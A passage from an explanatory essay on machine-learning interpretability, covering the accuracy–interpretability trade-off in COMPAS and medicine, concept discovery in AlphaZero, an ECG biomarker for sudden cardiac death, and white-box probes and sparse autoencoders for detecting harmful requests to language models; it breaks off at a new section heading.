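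But the example also shows that a more complex model isn't necessarily fairer. Reading the essays raises quality but lowers the disadvantaged group's share from 50% to 33%. The rule that raises both uses group membership to favour disadvantaged applicants, which the law may forbid. The proof also applies only to models that put different applicants into the same category. It doesn't cover a readable score that adds or subtracts points for every relevant feature, so it is more an argument against discarding information than against interpretability.

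### What disclosure can cost

Publishing a formula can help people manipulate it. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is for defendants to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. If Northpointe published the formula, defendants could work out which answer would lower their score. Rudin and colleagues note that criminal records are harder to manipulate than survey answers. A public rule based on age and past offences would therefore carry less of this risk.

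Checking a model can also expose the people it scores. ProPublica published defendants' real names with its data, and Rudin and colleagues printed some of those names beside lists of criminal charges to show that the scores looked wrong. The records were already public, but that may be little comfort to the people named. Testing outcomes by group also reduces privacy, because somebody needs to know each person's group. Blattner and colleagues used estimates of race based on names and addresses. Asking people directly would probably be more accurate, but it would add another sensitive fact to their files.

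A regulator could reduce these drawbacks by inspecting the model and data in confidence, which would also protect trade secrets. The public would then have to trust the regulator's competence as well as its honesty. Several groups of researchers had published analyses of COMPAS before Rudin and colleagues noticed that the scores didn't fit the documentation, and a single inspector could easily have missed the mismatch.

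## What interpretability costs in accuracy, and how people weigh the two

Hospitals and courts could simply use interpretable models if these always predicted as well as black boxes. Many developers assume that a model people can understand will make more wrong predictions. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, illustrated this with a graph in which the most accurate kinds of model were the hardest to explain. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the graph wasn't based on data and that its axes had no units.

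### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions that rely on structured data, which is data in tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of past offences. She argues that on such data, neural networks and other black boxes often do no better than much simpler models, as long as the data is well prepared.

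One of her examples is a model that an algorithm called CORELS derived from the Broward County records. It predicts a new arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences.
- The defendant has more than three past offences.

COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives on the same data, although it needs more than 130 pieces of information. Such long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of 130-entry forms will have at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

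In 2018 FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results. The team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and then reprocessed the data.

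Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. When data are limited, many models are often almost equally accurate, even though they work differently and disagree about individual cases. The models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best make up what she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, a simpler model can probably imitate one of its members closely enough to belong to the set too. She suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

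This argument gives reason to expect an accurate simple model, but it doesn't guarantee one. It is probably strongest when the data leave a lot of uncertainty about the outcome, as in predicting arrests. A photograph contains far more information about what it shows, so fewer models may be nearly as accurate as the best one, and there is less reason to expect a simple model among them.

Even if a good simple model exists, someone has to find it. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises:

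share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the accuracy a developer would give up to shorten the list by one rule. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of five rules that gets 20% of cases wrong scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, while a list of twelve rules that gets 18% wrong scores 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. The algorithm chooses the list with the lower score, which here is the shorter one, even though it makes more mistakes. Checking every possible list would take too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically and took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

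Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more work and expertise to build, and that companies find it hard to profit from a model anyone can copy. She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least show how much accuracy the black box adds.

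Babic and Cohen think that choosing an interpretable model will sometimes mean choosing a less accurate one, in medicine and elsewhere. But they would rather face that loss openly than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

### Comparisons on tables of data

Recent benchmarks mostly support Rudin's view of structured data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, with terms for single inputs and for pairs of inputs. On 300 datasets, the model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods and performed about as well as boosted trees, black boxes that combine many small decision trees.

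The additive model's performance also fell less on unfamiliar cases than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. For each of 40 datasets, the researchers removed a whole region of the inputs from the training data and tested the models on that region.

However, an additive model of this kind can be hard to read. It has a term for each input and each pair of inputs, so a table with 20 inputs produces 20 curves and 190 surfaces. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version with only the curves, which would be much easier to follow, performed worse. Simplifying a readable model can therefore make it less accurate, even when the original is as accurate as a black box.

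Black boxes have improved too. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that learns from a huge number of tables and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that came 11th of 99 methods on a benchmark of 51 datasets. Its rating was 1,676, on a scale where a standard random forest (another combination of decision trees) scores 1,000. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, which reflect how often one method beats another but not by how much, so a model could get a very high rating by always winning by a tenth of a percentage point.

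In one medical task, the difference in performance was small. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an additive model with boosted trees and foundation models. The additive model scored 0.8430 on the study's performance measure, and TabICL, a foundation model, scored 0.8440. The additive model took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

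Earlier comparisons had similar results. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. The alternatives included boosted trees and neural networks but not the newer foundation models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though their advantage shrank over time.

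But even when the average difference in accuracy is small, the difference on some datasets can be larger. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a test on nearly 100 datasets in which using an interpretable model didn't reduce accuracy on almost 70% of them, though it presumably did on the rest. A hospital can't tell from the average whether an interpretable model would be less accurate on its own data.

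Developers can't easily tell which interpretable model to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, additive models and methods that search for a mathematical formula usually did best. For yes-or-no questions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would be. Developers may therefore need to try several methods, and those that search for especially simple models take much longer to train.

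### When overall accuracy hides the difference

The size of the trade-off also depends on how people will use the predictions. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models on two public policy tasks. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to identify houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

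The researchers assumed that tutors and assessors had time for only a quarter of the cases, so they measured precision as well as accuracy. Precision here is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that the model ranks highest.

| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
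| Houses, precision | 85% | 78% |

If the county chose the interpretable model, 780 of every 1,000 inspections would be at the intended houses, compared with 850 for the black box, even though the two are almost equally accurate. The interpretable models were decision trees and linear and logistic regressions, so a modern additive model might have narrowed this gap.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important input. On average, people did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. For instance, people who saw a decision tree often picked the top input as the most important, even when it wasn't.

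The question about the most important input confused some participants, and the experiment didn't test whether they could spot wrong predictions. The results still suggest that an organisation could give up accuracy for a supposedly interpretable model and gain no understanding.

### Images and language

The trade-off is harder to avoid with images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would neither predict well nor make sense. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in this field, but she argues that developers can build some interpretability into the networks.

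Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It may find that the head looks like one clay-coloured sparrow's and the throat like another's, and it adds up these similarities to reach its answer. Networks of this kind have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. Because the comparisons are part of the calculation, they describe the network more faithfully than a heatmap does. But the network also learns how to judge similarity, and people can't read that part of the calculation.

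Language poses a similar problem. What a word contributes to a sentence depends on the words around it, so a model that gave each word a fixed number of points would miss much of the meaning. Chatbots instead rely on networks with far too many weights for anyone to step through. Anyone who insisted on a fully interpretable model would have to give up most of what chatbots can do.

### A break-even example

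When a person makes the final decision, a less accurate model can still lead to better decisions if the person catches more of its errors. For a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so:

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − af

Here a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the user catches, and f is the share of its right answers that the user wrongly overrides. The following numbers are only illustrative:

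| Model | a | c | f | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.892 |
| Interpretable, more errors caught | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.898 |
| Interpretable, no more errors caught | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.874 |
| Interpretable, more errors caught but more wrong overrides | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.890 |

The black box is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The user corrects 10 of its 100 errors but overrides 18 of its right answers, which leaves 892 correct decisions. For the interpretable model to do as well with the same rate of wrong overrides, the user would have to correct about 25% of its errors, compared with 10% of the black box's.

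People don't necessarily catch more errors when they can read the model. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, seeing the model's weights often made people worse at correcting a large mistake. Reading the model could also make users overconfident. If they override 3% of its right answers instead of 2%, the advantage disappears, as the last row of the table shows.

The same two-point gap becomes harder to make up as models improve. Suppose the black box is right 99% of the time and the interpretable model 97%, with the other black-box figures unchanged. The user would then have to catch about 69% of the interpretable model's errors to do as well as with the black box.

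In this example, the black box would do best without the user, with an accuracy of 0.900, so an organisation that cares only about accuracy should let it decide alone. If the law or patients require a person to make the decision, the interpretable model could be the better choice.

The formula also assumes the model's accuracy is known, but test data can hide faults such as the asthma error in the pneumonia model. If developers remove such faults from a model they can read, it may be more accurate in practice than a black box with the same test score.

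### Medicine without explanations

Some writers think doctors should use the most accurate system. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows how. He concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" without assurance of some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

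Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2020. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most people would probably choose the AI surgeon, but the example gives the cure rates, which are the hardest thing to know. Developers usually know how accurately a model predicts, but not how many more patients recover because a hospital uses it. Hatherley and colleagues base much of their reply on this difference. A diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor believes it and responds well, and the outcome may also depend on insurers, courts and the hospital's other procedures. The researchers note that even very accurate medical AI systems lacked evidence that they benefited patients.

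They also argue that doctors may refuse to use a system they can't understand. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they are experts or the algorithm seems opaque. Even if this is prejudice, a slightly less accurate system doctors use could help more patients than a more accurate one they ignore. And some doctors don't need great accuracy. One pathologist wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologist would then examine.

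These are good reasons to test a system in a hospital before judging it by its accuracy. They don't show that interpretable systems usually help patients more, because doctors can also misuse or ignore a system they understand. Hospitals might also build trust in a black box by involving respected doctors in its development. A similar approach seems to have worked at the fashion company described earlier.

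The comparison with drugs also supports a narrower conclusion than London's. It is reasonable to use a treatment nobody understands if there is good evidence that patients do better with it. By the same standard, a black box would be acceptable if a trial showed that it improved patients' health, but accurate predictions on old records would not be enough.

Hatherley and colleagues object to always putting accuracy first, but they don't want to ban black boxes from medicine. London objects to a blanket preference for simplicity. Both positions allow a hospital to choose an interpretable model if there is evidence that patients benefit enough to make up for its errors. They still disagree, largely about who has to produce that evidence.

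### What the public wants

People say they value interpretability, but many would give it up for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of 2,475 people in total, none of them AI experts. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 different uses, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

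People in representative samples from the United States and Britain rated the importance of interpretability at about 3.7 on average. They considered it more important when a decision had serious consequences or allocated a scarce resource. A further experiment varied these two conditions separately, in cases such as allocating vaccines, and each raised the ratings.

But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first, most strongly under the same two conditions. Nussberger and colleagues warn that these attitudes could encourage the spread of AI systems that make important ethical decisions nobody can easily explain.

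Two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members, spent five days comparing AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. In medical scenarios they favoured accuracy, which Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge seems to support London's view of what patients want. In other scenarios they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. Their reasons included giving people a chance to learn how to improve their prospects and making bias easier to find and correct.

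A Danish survey seems to contradict these results. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 adults to choose between imaginary medical AI systems. Each person made 12 choices, with three systems to choose from each time and the option of rejecting all of them. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered:

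| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well the decision can be explained | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the disease is | 1.5% |

Explanations seem to matter about four times as much as performance, but this ratio depends on the options people saw. Explanations ranged from none to as good as a doctor's, while performance ranged only from as good as a doctor's to "significantly better", so nobody had to consider a system that performed worse than a doctor. Ploug and colleagues say that including such systems would probably have changed the weight of performance, but they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt them.

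The Danish results may therefore be compatible with the others. People might insist on a certain level of accuracy and care more about explanations once a system has reached it. The survey gave no error rates, so it can't show how many extra wrong diagnoses people would accept in exchange for an explanation.

### Whether a preference is evidence of a benefit

Someone may want an explanation because they expect it to protect them, for instance by helping a doctor notice a mistake, but their preference doesn't show that it will. Most survey respondents probably don't know how often doctors who see an explanation still miss errors, and they might care less about explanations if they did.

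People who value understanding for its own sake benefit from a true explanation even if it changes nothing else. But people can call something important without giving anything up for it. In the loan experiments described earlier, people undervalued explanations that would have helped them, and some avoided explanations altogether.

Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes instead of real choices because people were debating policy before systems with different degrees of interpretability were in wide use. Ploug and colleagues argue that such preferences should count in public policy because respect for autonomy means giving people a chance to pursue their own interests, and because elected governments should represent what people want. Both reasons hold even without proof that the preference leads to better health, but they apply equally to the preference for accuracy that other studies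 found.

Ploug and colleagues also think a general policy should draw on views that people form away from the distress of a real medical decision. Over a third of the Danish respondents had a chronic illness, and respondents who had more contact with the health service gave much the same weight to explanations as everyone else. This lessens the worry that healthy people don't know what they would want if they were ill.

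## Learning new knowledge from models

The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability matters most to people who will keep using a model. A scientist may instead want to learn from it. If a model has learned a pattern nobody knew about, interpretability might reveal the pattern, and people could then use it without the model. For example, a doctor who learns a new warning sign can look for it in any patient.

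Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. They argue that most interpretability research stays in the overlap because researchers look for concepts they already have. They wanted to find knowledge that only the machine had. One sign that such knowledge exists came from a match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo surprised both the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with a strong move that people still discuss.

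### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that its internal activations encoded many human chess concepts. The study looked mainly for concepts that people had already named, and this part of the work could not discover new ones.

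Schut and colleagues needed a method that didn't start from names. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. Each position produces a list of numbers inside the network. If z⁺ₜ is the list after *t* moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the list after *t* moves of a rejected one, a concept is a list *v* that solves:

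minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every *t*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *v*. Keeping that sum small makes most of *v* zero, so the concept involves only a few of the network's numbers. For example, the lists might be (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) for the rejected one, with the preferred line required to score at least 1 higher. Without some minimum gap, a *v* of all zeros would satisfy the inequality. The *v* with the smallest ‖v‖₁ is then (0, 0.25, 0), which uses only the second number. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

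To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained on some of those positions and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
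- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The second filter can show that an idea is unusual in human games, but a grandmaster might know it and rarely get to play it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece.

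### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each studied three or four, with a different set for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move:

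| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. This error seems too small, because results that vary this much between concepts imply a standard error of about 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant with the larger error.

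In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first and retreated to e3 only after a pawn attacked it. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from none of four to two of four. Schut and colleagues try to describe the concept in words but warn that their description may not capture it, so a player might be able to use an idea that nobody can state precisely.

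The experiment had no control group. The players may have improved because the later puzzles happened to be easier, or because the first ones taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but think the second is less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They could have tested the second possibility by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to ordinary positions.

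An earlier version of AlphaZero learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones, but training on the selected positions also made it better at random positions. The selected positions may therefore be good training material in general, as well as examples of a particular idea.

The results are decent evidence that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices in positions selected this way. They can't show that the players learned these particular concepts, that the lessons lasted, or that the players won more games afterwards. Chess players had already been learning from AlphaZero by studying its games directly, and the experiment doesn't show whether extracting concepts works better than this.

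*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) nevertheless lists the study among the relatively few in interpretability that led to a specific use and tested it. But better chess does little for society, so unless understanding is worth funding for its own sake, the method would need to work in fields like medicine.

### A warning sign in the heartbeat

An implanted defibrillator can stop the abnormal heart rhythms that cause sudden death, but doctors have to know who needs one. Their usual test measures how well the heart pumps, and it misses most of the people who die suddenly. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict these deaths from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their data linked every ECG in a Swedish region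 to death certificates. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the network was an ordinary "workhorse" and that the interesting part was the data.

The researchers set aside 40% of the patients until a journal had provisionally accepted the paper. Among those patients, when one ECG preceded a sudden death and another didn't, the network gave the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. In the riskiest 2.2% of the sample, 7.0% died suddenly within a year, and the usual test had flagged only 13.9% of this group.

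These predictions could save lives even if no one understood them, but cardiologists couldn't learn from them what to look for. A heatmap showed which part of the ECG mattered but not what was wrong with it. The researchers therefore trained a second network to generate realistic ECGs. It started with a low-risk patient's heartbeat and altered the curve step by step to raise the first network's predicted risk. This works like a counterfactual explanation, except that the result is a picture of a whole heartbeat.

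Several of the changes were well-known signs of heart disease, but one was apparently new. In aVL, one of the 12 views that an ECG records, the main spike normally falls sharply and dips below the baseline. In the high-risk version, it fell more gradually and didn't dip below the baseline.

To test this sign separately from the network, the researchers measured how much the voltage changed from one reading to the next after the peak. In an invented example, a sharp fall with readings of 10, 2, −4 and 0 changes by 8, 6 and 4, an average of 6. A slurred fall with readings of 10, 7, 4 and 0 changes by 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3.3. The researchers also measured how abruptly these changes varied. Low values on these measures went with higher risk in both the Swedish and the American data, even after the researchers accounted for standard ECG measurements. In a smaller dataset from Taiwan, the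 relationship was similar but not statistically significant.

The journal's anonymous referees questioned how new and specific the sign was, according to the *Peer Review File*. One pointed out that a missing dip in aVL also accompanies a known fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Obermeyer and colleagues replied that the new measurements added about as much predictive information as the usual indicator of that fault. Another referee was surprised that one view mattered so much. When the researchers trained a separate network on each view, they found most of the predictive information in every view, though people could see it most clearly in aVL.

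The shape of the curve also suggested a cause, fibrosis, which is a build-up of scar-like tissue. Fibrosis would create scattered obstacles in the heart muscle, and these could break up the electrical wave as it spreads. A small number of the patients had heart MRI scans, which reviewers checked without knowing who was at high risk. The riskiest tenth had significantly more of the faint, widespread marks that usually indicate fibrosis. This is independent evidence about the patients the network rated high-risk, but it doesn't directly link fibrosis to the slurred spike. Only a biopsy could confirm fibrosis, and Obermeyer and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

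This is a stronger case than the chess experiment because the researchers measured the sign without the network and tested it on patients in other countries. But doctors haven't yet shown that looking for the sign saves lives. High-risk patients with defibrillators died suddenly 54% less often than the researchers' analysis predicted, but doctors had chosen who received the devices, so a randomised trial is still necessary. Even then, hospitals would probably choose patients better by using the whole network than by looking for the sign. The main benefit of interpreting the network may be the hypothesis about fibrosis, which could lead to new treatments if correct.

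### Weaker leads and rediscoveries

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar attempt with less evidence behind it. The researchers studied Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect the disease, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. Earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on chemical marks on the DNA instead.

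Goodfire then built a logistic regression that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate group. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95. A regression based on the chemical marks scored 0.55, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.79. Fragment length is therefore a reasonable lead, but 25 people are too few to establish that it is a better sign of the disease than the chemical marks.

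Other studies have mostly rediscovered established biology. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Between 29% and 59% of the models' features matched entries in databases of known biology. The rest might represent new biology or noise, and the lack of a match can't show which.

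A match doesn't show that a model has learned causes, either. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared the effects of switching off features in the models with the effects of turning down real genes in experiments. The models got the direction of the effect right 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which.

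Rediscoveries are still useful for checking a method. The slurred spike is more credible because the same procedure also found signs that cardiologists already knew. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports a similar mix of known and new findings. A model of small antibodies had features for chemical bonds known to make them withstand heat, and for other parts of the molecule that nobody had linked to stability. Laboratory tests could check whether those other parts affect stability.

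### Is opacity really the obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2020), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a model without knowing how the model works. Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else, and argues that the main obstacle to the latter is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

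Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays put if just three match it, yet the board still ends up segregated. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city even without racist institutions, but not that they did so in any real city. Nobody had evidence that they did when Schelling introduced the model, though later surveys and studies provided some.

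None of this depended on the details of the program. Schelling could run the model with coins or on a computer, and nobody had to follow each coin's moves to understand the result. Sullivan concludes that opacity is not in itself a barrier, and that a neural network can also help people understand the world if enough evidence links it to the world. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that many others also see establishing this link as a major obstacle. Until researchers establish it, a model can explain only how something might happen.

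The Alzheimer's study supports Sullivan. Goodfire's researchers know that the model relies on the length of DNA fragments, and they put that property into a regression that people can read. They still don't know whether fragment length reflects the disease or a difference in how the samples were collected. Examining the model more closely wouldn't settle that, but a biological experiment might.

The ECG study is harder to reconcile with Sullivan's argument. The network predicted sudden deaths in Swedish patients who were not in its training data and dangerous heart rhythms in American ones, which is good evidence that it had found something real. But cardiologists couldn't learn what that was until the second network drew it. The researchers needed that drawing before they could suggest fibrosis as a cause and look for it in the MRI scans.

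Sullivan could reply that accurate predictions are not the right kind of evidence. In a later paper, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, not its inner details. But researchers have to identify those features before they can collect evidence about them, and with a neural network this usually takes some interpretability. Sullivan is probably right that nobody needs to trace every calculation, since the slurred spike became useful to researchers while most of the network was still unexplained.

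How much they need to know may also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for both stronger outside evidence and more transparency. A chess player who misunderstands AlphaZero may lose a game, but cardiologists who misunderstand the slurred spike could implant defibrillators in people who don't need them and reassure people who do.

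## Looking inside language models to make them safer

AI developers look inside language models to learn about the models themselves, whereas scientists study models to learn about subjects such as the heart or chess. Developers hope to read a language model's internal states, find out why it misbehaves or what its answers leave out, and then change its training or hold back its release.

White-box methods use a model's internal states, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Developers can already learn a lot with black-box methods by reading thousands of responses, changing a prompt to see what happens, or asking the model to explain itself. A white-box method makes a model safer only if it reveals something that these easier methods miss and the developer acts on it.

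### What the tools take in and give out

A language model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe turns an activation into a score for one property, such as whether the user is asking for something harmful. The developer has to choose the property in advance and collect examples with and without it.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to build such a detector, called difference-in-means. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1, 0) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the detector's weights, (2, 0, −2). To score a new request, the developer multiplies each number in its activation by the matching weight and adds the results, so a request with the activation (4, 2, 1) scores 8 + 0 − 2 = 6. This request counts as harmful because its score is above 2, the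 score of the point midway between the two averages. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. A trained probe also uses weights, but finds them by minimising its errors on the examples.

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Goodfire used in its Alzheimer's study, doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It takes an activation and gives a list of features from which it can approximately rebuild the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises:

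‖x − x̂‖² + λ × number of active features

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and λ sets the penalty for using more features. The features come without names, so another language model usually suggests a label for each one, and the label may be wrong.

A circuit is a group of features that together produce some behaviour. Circuit tracing diagrams the features active on one prompt, with arrows that estimate how strongly each feature influences later ones and the response. The diagram comes closer to explaining the calculation than a list of features does, but it covers only that prompt.

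Newer tools describe activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy takes an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and is trained to rebuild the activation as closely as possible, on the theory that it can succeed only if the description contains the right information. Another tool, the activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

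### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with the practical task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. They thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn a shortcut, and so do better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained detectors on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 model for 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included disguised harmful requests and harmless tasks that quoted a harmful request, such as finding synonyms for its key words.

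A linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they were given the autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation instead of the original, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information.

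The features did help the researchers find faults in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences. This may have helped the linear probe too, since it could have learned to rely on them. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without the features, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simpler methods were about as good at spotting such problems. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

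A probe is a white-box method, so the experiment shows that internal states can be useful for safety. The experiment is weaker evidence that understanding a model makes it safer, because the probe produces a score without an explanation. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether it detects a single concept of harm or a mixture of many. A company could use the probe as an alarm that takes little compute without understanding its model any better.

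### Changing what a model does

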